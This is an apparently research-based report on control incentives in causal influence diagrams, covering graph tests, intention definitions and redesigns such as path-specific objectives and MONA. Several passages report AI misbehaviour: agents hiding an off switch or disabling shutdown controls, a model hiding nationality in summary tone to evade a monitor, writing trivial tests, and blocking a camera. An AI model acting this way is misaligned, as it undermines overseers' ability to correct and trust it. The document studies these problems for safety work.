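In the three-node diagram with two values for D and X, a model is specified by six numbers: p_0, p_1, u_{00}, u_{01}, u_{10} and u_{11}. By the formula above, if decision 1 is the only best one, the incentive is absent only when p_1 = p_0 or u_{11} = u_{10}. If decision 0 is the only best one, it is absent only when p_1 = p_0 or u_{01} = u_{00}. The decisions tie only when p_1u_{11} + (1 − p_1)u_{10} = p_0u_{01} + (1 − p_0)u_{00}. If the six numbers are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 none of these equations holds and the incentive is present.

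For any other diagram with one decision and a directed path through X, the argument takes four steps.

1. Give every variable a fixed, finite set of at least two possible values. Treat each node's noise term as a random choice of a complete rule from the parents' values to the node's value, which is a form that every finite model can take. The coordinates are the probabilities of these rules.
2. Choose a context and two different decisions, a and d. Multiply the probability of the context by the change in expected utility when the agent chooses a and X_d replaces X. The result is a sum of products of the coordinates, so it is a polynomial.
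3. This polynomial is not zero everywhere. To see this, adapt the copying model. The first node after the decision takes one value if the decision is a and another if it isn't, and the rest of the path passes the difference on to the utility. Every observation is random, so the chosen context can arise. In this model the swap lowers expected utility. The polynomial is therefore zero only on a set without volume.
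4. Do the same for ties. The difference in expected utility between two decisions in a context, multiplied by the context's probability, is also a polynomial, and the adapted copying model makes it non-zero.

There are finitely many contexts and decisions, so the exceptions from steps 3 and 4 together have zero volume. In every other model, each context has a single best decision, and replacing X by its value under any other decision changes expected utility. So almost every model has the incentive in every context and for every alternative decision, whereas the completeness theorem guarantees only that at least one such model exists.

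With infinitely many possible values, there may be no finite list of coordinates in which to measure volume. *Nonparametric Bayesian networks are typically faithful* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) covers this case for independence. A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those the graph implies. The paper proves that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful, and that a faithful one stays faithful under small enough changes. The theorem is about independence, but the models in the table behave in a similar way. In the second row, nothing the system shows can polarise anyone. If political posts polarised one user in a million, they would become the best choice, and there would be an incentive of 0.0000004.

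### Almost always present, but often small

That last number is an example of how little "almost all" guarantees about an incentive's size. Suppose someone draws the six numbers of a three-node model independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that the incentive is exactly zero is zero, but the probability that its absolute value is below 0.01 is about 15 per cent, and in half of all models it is below about 0.07. The incentive is a product of two differences, so it is small whenever either difference is.

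Meek drew a similar conclusion about learning a graph from data. Exact violations of faithfulness have probability zero, so the ones that matter in practice are near violations, where a dependence exists but is too weak to detect. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* describes the unfaithful distributions as surfaces inside a cube. The surfaces have no volume, but the region close to them does, and sampling error makes it hard to tell a point in that region from a point on a surface. Similarly, when someone estimates a control incentive from data, a measured effect of zero may mean that there is no incentive or only a small one.

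### Why engineered systems can be exceptions

Whether a set of models has probability zero depends on how the models are drawn. The derivation assumes a smooth distribution over the parameters, but designers pick round numbers and write deterministic rules, so their models can fall in a set that has probability zero under a smooth distribution.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. In the clinic's booking system, there was no incentive on the email or the text alone, because either was enough and both always arrived. This depended on perfect delivery. If each arrives only 99 per cent of the time, independently, the patient attends with probability 0.9999. Replacing the email with the value it would have if no reminder were sent lowers this to 0.99, which creates an incentive of 0.0099 on the email, and the same holds for the text.

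Scoring rules can create ties as well. If a system earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, every method that always passes is equally good. If one of these methods depends on influencing a person's opinion and another doesn't, the model has no control incentive on opinion, as in the fifth row of the table. A finer score would make exact ties much rarer.

Designers may also cancel an incentive on purpose. Carey describes a family of methods called utility indifference, which remove the control incentive on a shutdown instruction by giving the agent a finely tuned compensatory reward if it receives one. For example, in the first model in the table, let X be 1 if the system stays on and 0 if it receives the instruction, and let D = 1 mean hiding the off switch. With U = 0.3 + 0.4X, the agent hides the switch. If the designers add a reward of 0.4 whenever the instruction arrives, the total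 is 0.7 either way, so every policy is optimal and the swap changes nothing.

The directed-path test still flags the instruction in this redesigned system, because X has arrows to both the original reward and the payment. The cancellation depends on exact numbers, which the graph doesn't contain. A payment of 0.39 leaves the agent with an incentive of 0.01 to stay on. A payment of 0.41 gives it an equal incentive to be shut down, so it will leave the switch in plain view. If the designers have to estimate the right payment from data, some error is nearly certain.

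The derivation is therefore a reasonable default for variables that depend on people, markets or weather, where nobody has set the parameters, but when the designers wrote a component's rule, reading that rule is better.

### Why the graph gives no information about size

Replacing 0.4 in the first model with any other number c gives an incentive of size |c| without changing the diagram, so the diagram sets no upper or lower limit on the incentive's size. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results, which can't be used to compare the strengths of different incentives.

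A path's length alone isn't evidence that its effect is weak. A path of twenty nodes, each copying the one before, passes on the whole effect. If each of five links copies its predecessor only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gives 0, 59 per cent of the effect gets through. The loss comes from noise in the links, which the graph doesn't show. The number of paths doesn't show the effect's strength either, since two paths through X may reinforce each other or cancel out.

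Even when all the functions are specified, the size of an incentive depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every utility by 10 makes every incentive ten times as large without changing what an optimal agent does. A modeller can therefore compare the incentive's size with the total gain from the decision. In the first row of the table, choosing political over apolitical posts gains 0.4, all through opinion. In the third row, it gains 0.401, of which 0.25 per cent comes through opinion.

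These shares are easy to interpret only when the separate effects sum to the total. The quantity in the definition is a natural indirect effect, a term from Pearl that both the 2020 and 2021 papers mention. The natural direct effect is the effect that remains when X keeps its actual value and everything else follows the new decision. In the invented recommender from the first section, changing only the users' opinions to what apolitical posts would have produced reduces clicks by 3.6. Changing only the posts reduces them by 4.6. Changing both reduces them by only 3.4, because moderate users prefer apolitical posts and polarised users prefer political ones. Opinion's share of the gain is therefore more than 100% if calculated from the indirect effect (3.6 out of 3.4), and negative if calculated from what is left after the direct effect (3.4 − 4.6 = −1.2). Designers can still use the 3.6, but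 only as a measure of the specific effect that the nested counterfactual defines.

### What PyCID computes

PyCID, the Python library that runs the directed-path test, works with both graphs and filled-in models. For a graph with one decision, Fox and colleagues describe functions that list the variables that admit each of four properties: value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. PyCID needs no numbers to list these variables or to draw the diagram with them highlighted.

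The user builds a model by adding the possible decisions and a probability table or function for each of the other nodes. The library then finds an optimal policy and calculates expected utility, optionally in a given context or under an intervention. It can also quantify the value of information and the total effect on one variable of setting another to different values. The package page by Fox and colleagues lists similar features for the current release, along with equilibria for models with several agents. Other functions generate random diagrams, which a user could fill with random numbers to see how often a flagged variable has an incentive of a given size.

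For the first model in the table, the user would enter the three arrows, the decisions 0 and 1, and the functions X = D and U = 0.3 + 0.4X. The solver returns the policy D = 1, with an expected utility of 0.7. Under apolitical posts X would certainly be 0, so the user can then calculate the expected utility of the same policy under the intervention X = 0, which is 0.3. The incentive is the difference, 0.4. When there is more than one best decision, as in the fifth row, the user has to repeat the calculation for each of them.

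If X is random, the user can average over its values. In the three-node diagram, with a as the actual decision,

E[U_{X_d}] = Σ_x P(X = x | do(D = d)) × E[U | do(D = a, X = x)],

and both factors are things the library can compute. If a variable such as the user's original opinions affects both X and U, the user makes this calculation for each of its values and then averages.

The method fails when a variable that the decision affects influences both X and the utility along separate paths. PyCID converts the functions a user enters into probability tables, which don't record how the same user would have reacted to different posts. Suppose posts affect a user's mood W, the opinion X copies the mood, and the utility U is 0.5D, plus 0.5 if opinion and mood match. Half of all users are calm and half are angry, whichever posts they see. Political posts (D = 1) are the best choice, with a utility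 of 1.

This description fits two models. In one, posts don't affect anybody's mood, so each user would have had the same mood, and therefore the same opinion, under apolitical posts. Swapping in that opinion changes nothing, and there is no incentive. In the other, political posts reverse every user's mood, making calm users angry and angry users calm. Swapping in the opinion each user would have had under apolitical posts then creates a mismatch with their actual mood, and utility falls to 0.5. Both models have the same probability tables, so a modeller who needs to tell them apart has to write down the structural functions and do this part of the calculation outside the library's tables.

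## What an incentive says about an agent's behaviour

If the calculation in the previous section shows that a model has a control incentive on X, an agent following any optimal policy influences X, and its expected utility depends on that influence. A designer can rely on both facts without knowing which optimal policy the agent will find.

The results of graphical tests for control incentives hold only for an agent that is optimal, pursues the utility in the model, and acts in the environment the model describes. Real systems can violate any of these conditions.

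### Agents that are not optimal

In the simplified recommender from earlier, political posts polarise the user and a click has probability 0.3 + 0.4X, so political posts are clicked with probability 0.7 and apolitical ones with probability 0.3. Suppose the system can also show long-form journalism, which polarises nobody and is clicked with probability 0.69 whatever the user thinks. Political posts are still the only optimal choice, and the incentive on opinion is still 0.4. But a system whose training stopped 0.01 short of the highest possible click probability might show only journalism and never polarise anyone.

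How good an agent must be before it acts on the incentive therefore depends on how much it loses by choosing the best option that leaves X alone (0.01 here), not on the size of the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe incentives as only some of the forces that shape behaviour, which also include computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment. For example, a recommender that learns by trial and error can't discover that political posts increase its reward if it never recommends them.

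### Goals that differ from the utility in the diagram

A trained agent may not pursue the utility that its training rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss an experiment in which di Langosco and others trained an agent on the normal game and then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and kept running to the end of the level. A diagram with the coin as its utility would therefore misrepresent what this agent pursues, even though it correctly shows what training rewarded.

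Instructions can have a similar effect on language models. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) describes a game with four roles: industrialist, government, activist and citizen. Some agents received a description of their role's identity and motivations, while others were told only to act strategically. Some saw the full table of payoffs, while others had to infer the incentives from a story. Once they could see the payoffs, agents that maximised payoff reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own move. Agents driven by their role kept to actions that suited it even when other actions had higher payoffs.

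A "no" from the directed-path test also applies only to the utility drawn in the diagram. The soundness proof shows that no policy gains any of that utility through a variable the test rules out. If the agent has learned to pursue something else, that variable may still lie on a path to it.

It isn't always obvious which utility to draw, even when a system's workings are fully known. Carey considers a Q-learning agent, which estimates the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the test finds a control incentive on the future state of the environment, because the action affects the state and the state affects the reward. If the node is the estimated reward, the test finds no such incentive, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The agent is the same in both diagrams, so its influence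 on the future state may be just as finely tuned to the reward in the second. The actor and critic earlier in this report raise the same difficulty, and the cautious choice is to draw the reward that drives the learning.

### Beliefs that differ from the diagram

An agent chooses according to its own model of the world. Suppose political posts polarise users, and the probability of a click is 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.3X, where D is 1 for a political post and X is 1 for a polarised user. The click probability is then 0.7 for political posts and 0.3 for apolitical ones, and the incentive on opinion is 0.3. But the system's internal model treats opinions as fixed, so it predicts only the direct gain of 0.1. The system still shows political posts and polarises its users, although that effect does not influence its choice.

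Conversely, if posts can't change opinions but the system's model includes that effect, the system may choose posts in order to polarise people. The designers' diagram, which is correct, has no arrow from posts to opinions, so the test finds no control incentive on opinions. The system does gain nothing by trying to polarise people, but the test result doesn't rule out that it will try.

Philosophers have a standard example of acting on incomplete beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His driving causes the death he wanted, but few people would say that he killed the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle.

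### Intention

The Louis example is about intention, which depends on an agent's reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define it by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent that chooses action a intends to affect X if X belongs to a set of variables Z that meets two conditions:

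- For some alternative action a′, E[U_a] ≤ E[U_{a′, Z_a}]. The right-hand side is the expected utility of a′ when every variable in Z takes the value that a would have given it.
- No smaller subset of Z is enough to satisfy the first condition.

The agent's own probabilities and utilities determine the expectations. The alternatives come from a reference set that the modeller chooses.

Suppose an heir plants a bomb at a restaurant table where two relatives are having lunch. If only the first relative's death is worth anything to him, say 100, then guaranteeing that death makes staying at home just as good as planting the bomb, so he intends the first death and not the second. If each death is worth 50, guaranteeing only one makes staying at home worth 50, while planting the bomb is worth 100. Staying at home is as good as planting the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends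 both. The second condition excludes bystanders, whose deaths are worth nothing to him.

The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each costs 1 to run. He picks the first, for a utility of 8. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, since neither alone is worth 8. If the second programme is added to the set, he intends to support only schools, because that programme would be worth 9 with five schools guaranteed.

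Ward and colleagues keep the main idea but apply it to particular outcomes in particular settings of the noise. Their example is a recommender that earns a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The system can't cause this, so under their definition it doesn't intend the user to "watch" in those cases. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends a specific outcome only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can include outcomes the agent can't influence and leave out others that were the reason for its choice.

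### Why intention has the same graph test

Carey calls Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea additive intent, because it gives the alternative policy the better policy's influence on Z. He adds a mirror image, subtractive intent. This keeps the better policy but gives Z the values that the alternative would have produced, and it is present if utility then falls to the alternative's level or below. Again, Z must be as small as possible. (His appendix restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first condition with a strict inequality. The original allows equality, which the copying model needs.)

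The same directed-path criterion applies to all these notions. When the test rules out an incentive on X, fixing X doesn't change utility, as in the earlier soundness proof. Any set Z that includes X therefore works just as well without X, so X can't belong to a smallest set.

In the copying model, the optimal choice is 1, with a utility of 1. If the agent chose 0 but X stayed at 1, the utility would still be 1, so there is additive intent. If the agent chose 1 but X were 0, the utility would be 0, the same as for choosing 0, so there is subtractive intent.

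A negative test result therefore rules out both a control incentive and intention, provided the diagram matches the agent's beliefs. If the result is positive, the difference between the two matters.

### Models in which they come apart

The tests for a control incentive and for subtractive intent both hold the agent's decision fixed and change X. A control incentive is present if expected utility changes at all, whereas subtractive intent requires it to fall to the level of the alternative decision or lower. The test for additive intent changes the decision and holds X fixed.

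Four versions of the cut-down recommender show the differences. In all four, political posts polarise the user and get a click with probability 0.7, while apolitical posts leave the user moderate and get a click with probability 0.3. The versions differ only in what would happen if political posts left the user moderate or apolitical posts polarised the user, and no choice of posts produces either combination.

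| How clicks arise | Political posts, moderate user | Apolitical posts, polarised user | Control incentive on opinion | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only opinion matters | 0.3 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Posts and opinion each add 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Either is enough | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Both are needed | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | no | yes |

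In the second row, polarisation accounts for half of the gain from political posts, so there is a control incentive of 0.2. But the system would prefer political posts whether the user was certain to stay moderate or to become polarised, so opinion alone isn't its reason for showing them. In the third row, the system loses nothing if the user stays moderate, because political posts get the clicks by themselves. But if the user were going to be polarised anyway, apolitical posts would do just as well, so there is additive intent.

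Verdicts on intention also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the diagram has another node for whether the post catches the user's eye, and this node carries the whole direct effect of posts on clicks. In the second row, guaranteeing either the eye-catching post or the polarised opinion alone gives apolitical posts only 0.5, but guaranteeing both gives 0.7. The smallest set now contains both, so the system intends to polarise the user, although nothing about the system or the user has changed. With the extra node, both kinds of intent appear in all four rows. The control incentive does not change, because the swap on opinion gives the same numbers.

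Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this dependence on the choice of variables. They discuss a runaway trolley that someone can divert onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but does not intend his death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death.

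### Which notion is closer to "trying"

Intention is closer to what people usually mean by trying to influence something. It leaves out effects that lower the agent's utility, which the control incentive counts, as in the previous section's model where polarised users clicked less. It also handles redundancy better. The clinic's booking system has no control incentive on the email alone, because the text message is enough. But it does intend the email to arrive, because if the email were guaranteed to arrive, sending no reminder would do just as well. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues similarly called an earlier version of intention more refined than their own concept, because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does.

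Identifying a control incentive takes less information than identifying an intention. A control incentive is defined without a reference set or the agent's beliefs, and it covers every optimal policy at once. It therefore suits the design stage, when there is no particular policy or set of beliefs to examine. Intention is better for explaining why a running system did something, if the modeller includes enough variables to distinguish its possible reasons.

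### Inferring intentions from behaviour

A diagram doesn't show a trained system's beliefs and utility, so Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that uses only behaviour. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, lead the agent to change its policy. The definition is useful when the agent's learned goal is in doubt, because the observer doesn't need to know that goal to apply it.

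Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with their belief-based definition if the agent is optimal under every possible intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. The first condition is very demanding, and they say it is unclear how far language models meet it.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to the CoinRun experiments. When di Langosco and others put the coin right in front of the agent trained on the normal game, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that a full check would cover every smallest set of outcomes, which is infeasible in practice.

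They also tried the method on GPT-4 by adding to the prompt a sentence that guaranteed some outcome and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed.

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to get medical help.
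- GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana" and dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.
- When the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered towards "monkey". Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana". The intermediate step was thus an instrumental goal.
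- A user asked for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 supplied it. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, naming it in English, GPT-4 refused.

Taken literally, the last result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. On both readings, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.

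The same problem could affect the aspirin example, since a user who has already called an ambulance may also seem more reliable. The demonstrations are single exchanges, with no count of how often the replies changed, so they are more useful as illustrations of the method than as measurements of GPT-4.

### Testing whether agents act on an incentive

A more systematic test is to vary whether agents benefit from influencing something and count how often they do it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven tasks to carry out through a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to preserve a training run before a cost-control system ended it. The official options were to export the results or ask for an extension, and the shortcut was to disable the shutdown controls.

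Each task had eight variants that changed one thing at a time, such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official procedure could succeed. With three repetitions, there were 1,680 runs. A program scored each run from the computer's final state, without relying on the model's stated reasoning.

Agents took the shortcut, or a similar prohibited step, in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Blocking the official procedure raised the rate the most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

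This fits the definition quite well if the utility is success at the task. While the official procedure works, an agent can succeed without touching the shutdown controls, so at least one optimal policy doesn't rely on them and there is no control incentive. Once the procedure is blocked, the agent can succeed only by taking the shortcut, so there is a control incentive.

Agents nevertheless passed up the shortcut, the only way to succeed, in at least 72 per cent of the blocked variant's runs. Each variant had 210 runs, so the increase amounts to 33 runs. All eight variants together had only 86 shortcuts, so the blocked variant had at most 59. Since the rules forbade the shortcut, agents were evidently not pursuing task success alone. A modeller who drew task success as the only utility would overpredict how often agents take the shortcut.

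The results also varied greatly between agents in the same environments. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases. The directed-path test can't explain that difference, because all ten models faced the same tasks and the test would give the same result for each.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid inferring a motive from an action. They point out that models facing shutdown had high rates of sabotage in earlier experiments, but a later analysis found that ambiguous instructions explained much of it. Comparing variants helps because an agent that takes the shortcut more often when it needs to is responding to the shortcut's usefulness.

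A test like this can show that particular agents act on an incentive that the graph only allows. A low rate of such behaviour is weaker evidence that agents won't act on the incentive, because the test covers only certain agents and situations. A later model that is better at the task, or less likely to follow the rules, could behave differently in the same environment.

### Carey's limits on practical use

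In the last chapter of his thesis, Carey notes that only a handful of studies have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. He attributes this partly to designers often lacking the causal knowledge they need. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers would have to know either how the system represents that manipulation or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

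A theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of changed environments must have learned their causal structure, so designers could try to extract the agent's own model and analyse it. Carey doubts that this would be easy. Real systems don't adapt to every possible change, so they needn't have a complete causal model, and whatever they do know may be spread over millions of weights. He suggests testing whether advanced agents contain causal models, as researchers have begun to do with systems that play chess and Othello.

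Carey's second concern is relevance to safety. A graph can't show how strong an incentive is, and some safety questions have little to do with incentives. For example, an AI system might benefit from explaining its decisions and still be unable to do so. He therefore recommends starting from a safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and using incentive concepts where they help.

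Control incentives remain hard to measure because they are counterfactual quantities, which no experiment can observe directly. Even an agent's own causal model may not contain the answer, since the theorem guarantees only that it can predict the effects of interventions. Carey concludes that researchers will have to add independence assumptions or find definitions that are easier to test if they want to measure an incentive's strength from realistic data. The behavioural tests are a step towards easier definitions, since they only require putting a coin in front of an agent and watching what it does.

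## Removing an incentive by changing the objective, and what can still happen

If the directed-path test flags a variable that a designer wants to protect, the designer has to change the system so that no directed path leads from the decision to the variable, or so that none leads from the variable to a utility. By the theorem, either change is enough to ensure that no policy gains any of the stated utility through that variable. Deleting an arrow from the diagram while the effect remains in the system only makes the diagram wrong.

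In the recommender, the path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. Carey and colleagues point out that the designers can do little about the first link, since people react to what they read. But the designers choose the objective, so they can break the link between opinions and clicks.

Breaking the second link requires that no utility node be the protected variable or a descendant of it. Real clicks descend from influenced opinions, and viewing time, subscription renewals and the ratings that users give after seeing the posts probably do too. Suppose a team takes clicks out of the objective but keeps a small bonus for renewals. If opinions affect renewals, the bonus restores the path and the test flags opinions again, however small the bonus is.

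### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues proposed a redesign in 2020, which Everitt and colleagues used again in 2021. It rewards the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a prediction model that takes as input the posts and the system's model of the user's original opinions.

In the diagram, predicted clicks become the utility node. An arrow from the model of original opinions to the utility replaces the one from influenced opinions. The other five arrows stay, including the one from posts to influenced opinions. A backward search from predicted clicks reaches the posts, the model and the original opinions, but not influenced opinions, so the test finds no control incentive on influenced opinions. It still finds one on predicted clicks, which is what the designers want, since the system should have a reason to choose posts well.

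In the invented example for the first recommender, 90 per cent of users are moderate and 10 per cent are polarised before they see any posts, and two-thirds of the moderate users are persuadable. A system that maximises real clicks shows political posts to everyone. Moderate users then click 8 times on average, because the persuadable ones become polarised, whereas they would click 5 times on apolitical posts. Under the new objective, if the system's model of original opinions is accurate, the prediction for a moderate user is 4 clicks on political posts and 5 on apolitical ones. The system therefore shows apolitical posts to moderate users and political posts only to users who were already polarised.

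Carey and colleagues add the condition that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. Suppose the team trains the predictor on logs from the old system, in which users who started out moderate and saw political posts clicked 8 times on average. The predictor then learns 8 instead of 4, and the redesigned system chooses the same posts as the old one.

| Objective | Posts for users who start moderate | Users polarised afterwards | Real clicks per user |
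|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | political | 70% | 8.2 |
| Predicted clicks, with opinions held at their original value | apolitical | 10% | 5.5 |
| Predicted clicks, with a predictor trained on the old logs | political | 70% | 8.2 |

The second and third rows have the same diagram. In both, the predictor's only inputs are the posts and the model of original opinions, so the test correctly finds no control incentive on influenced opinions. The diagram can't show that the predictor in the third row has learned what polarised users do.

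Carey and colleagues suggest meeting the condition either by using a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another or by training the predictor on data in which each user saw only one post. One post per user leaves little time for opinions to change, but it discards nearly all of a platform's data. Treating posts as independent avoids this loss, but the assumption fails whenever one post changes how the user reacts to the next. The choice of data matters here too, because the fifth click in a log already reflects the first four posts.

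The model of original opinions also goes out of date. If the company updates it every night, Tuesday's "original" opinions are opinions that Monday's posts helped form. A system trained to maximise predicted clicks over the whole week then has a path from Monday's posts through Monday's influenced opinions and Tuesday's model to Tuesday's predicted clicks. To remove this path, the company can freeze the model, which makes recommendations stale, or train each day's choice on that day's predictions alone.

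In his thesis, Carey revises the redesign so that the system is rewarded for the clicks the user would give if they had first seen inert posts, which leave preferences alone. In the earlier notation, this reward is U_{O_d}, where the alternative decision d is to show inert posts, so the quantity that defined the incentive becomes the objective. Opinions can still develop as they would have without the system's influence. Designers need extra assumptions to estimate these hypothetical clicks, as with any nested counterfactual. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who give one suitable set of assumptions and infer the clicks roughly by estimating a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over a long series of interactions.

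### Path-specific objectives

The same idea works for other variables and longer processes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be inappropriate for designers to rank them. A market price can be another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. Their method trains an agent on only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate variables.

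It builds on Judea Pearl's path-specific effects, which measure how much an action changes an outcome through selected arrows only. The calculation for one action goes as follows.

1. Choose the delicate variables Z, a default action ā, and a policy π that stands in for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out Z_ā, the values that Z would take if the agent chose ā.
3. Score each possible action a by the utility it would bring if Z took the values Z_ā and everything else responded to a.

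Up to a constant, this score is the effect of a along all the paths that avoid Z. An agent that is optimal for it behaves as if the environment had no arrows to Z from its actions or from the rest of the state. The arrows from the rest of the state must also be removed, because an action could otherwise affect Z indirectly. With both sets removed, no directed path leads from the action to Z, so the test rules out a control incentive on Z.

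Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to estimate Z_ā.

| Baseline | Value given to Z | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what Z would become under a trusted default policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
| State | what a rule for Z's usual development predicts | knowledge of how Z tends to change |
| Fixed | its present value | a record of Z, and little natural change |

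The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks uses the fixed baseline. In all three cases, the value filled in for Z must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designers instead fill in the values that Z takes under the agent's policy, they get ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive returns.

Over several time steps, no experiment can measure these effects without extra assumptions. For example, a user's loyalty to the platform affects future clicks directly, which is an allowed path. It also affects how often the user returns and so how their preferences develop, which is a forbidden path. The calculation needs the same user's loyalty after the actual post for the first path and after the default post for the second. A simulation can supply both values, but with real users the estimate may be wrong. An error in Z_ā doesn't restore the incentive as long as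 the estimate doesn't depend on the action.

In the first experiment, an agent in a small game tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. Subtracting a penalty of 11 for the push, which the agent never sees, would bring its score to −1. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed predicts no reward from the short route, so it takes the long one and earns 1 with or without the penalty.

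Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. When that happened, it took the short way, since the person was already in the river. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. They regard this behaviour as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable without causing them on purpose.

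The second experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every 10 steps, a selection procedure replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as a legitimate target, and changed the score used for selection. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and little effect on loyalty. Training took less than 15 per cent longer.

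Removing the incentive did not stop preferences from drifting in the simulation. They drifted even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated people come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed up the drift by repeating the same topics. Removing the incentive makes such a system safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think political beliefs may be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals relied on it without acknowledging it.

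### Training on one step at a time

A designer can also remove the incentive to control future variables by shortening the period over which the agent earns its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that takes several steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action receives only its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows.

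The argument for MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses causal influence diagrams. In ordinary training, later rewards are utility nodes for the current action, so every later state that affects them lies on a path from the action to a utility. MONA removes later rewards from the current action's objective. Its theorem states that the agent has a control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but none on later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. Strictly, the diagram shows only that the incentives listed as present are possible. The agent could still target the overseer, since it gains if it can make a poor action look promising.

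Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality and matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries and avoided the monitor that looked for it. With MONA it scored about as well as is possible without nationality.
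- In a grid world, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned over many steps blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The one-step agent didn't.

The loan experiment also shows how the incentive can return. The team tried replacing the overseer's estimate with a score computed by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The trained model soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's sentiment, where the frozen copy detected it. In the diagram, the approval score had become a descendant of the summary's later consequences, which restored the path.

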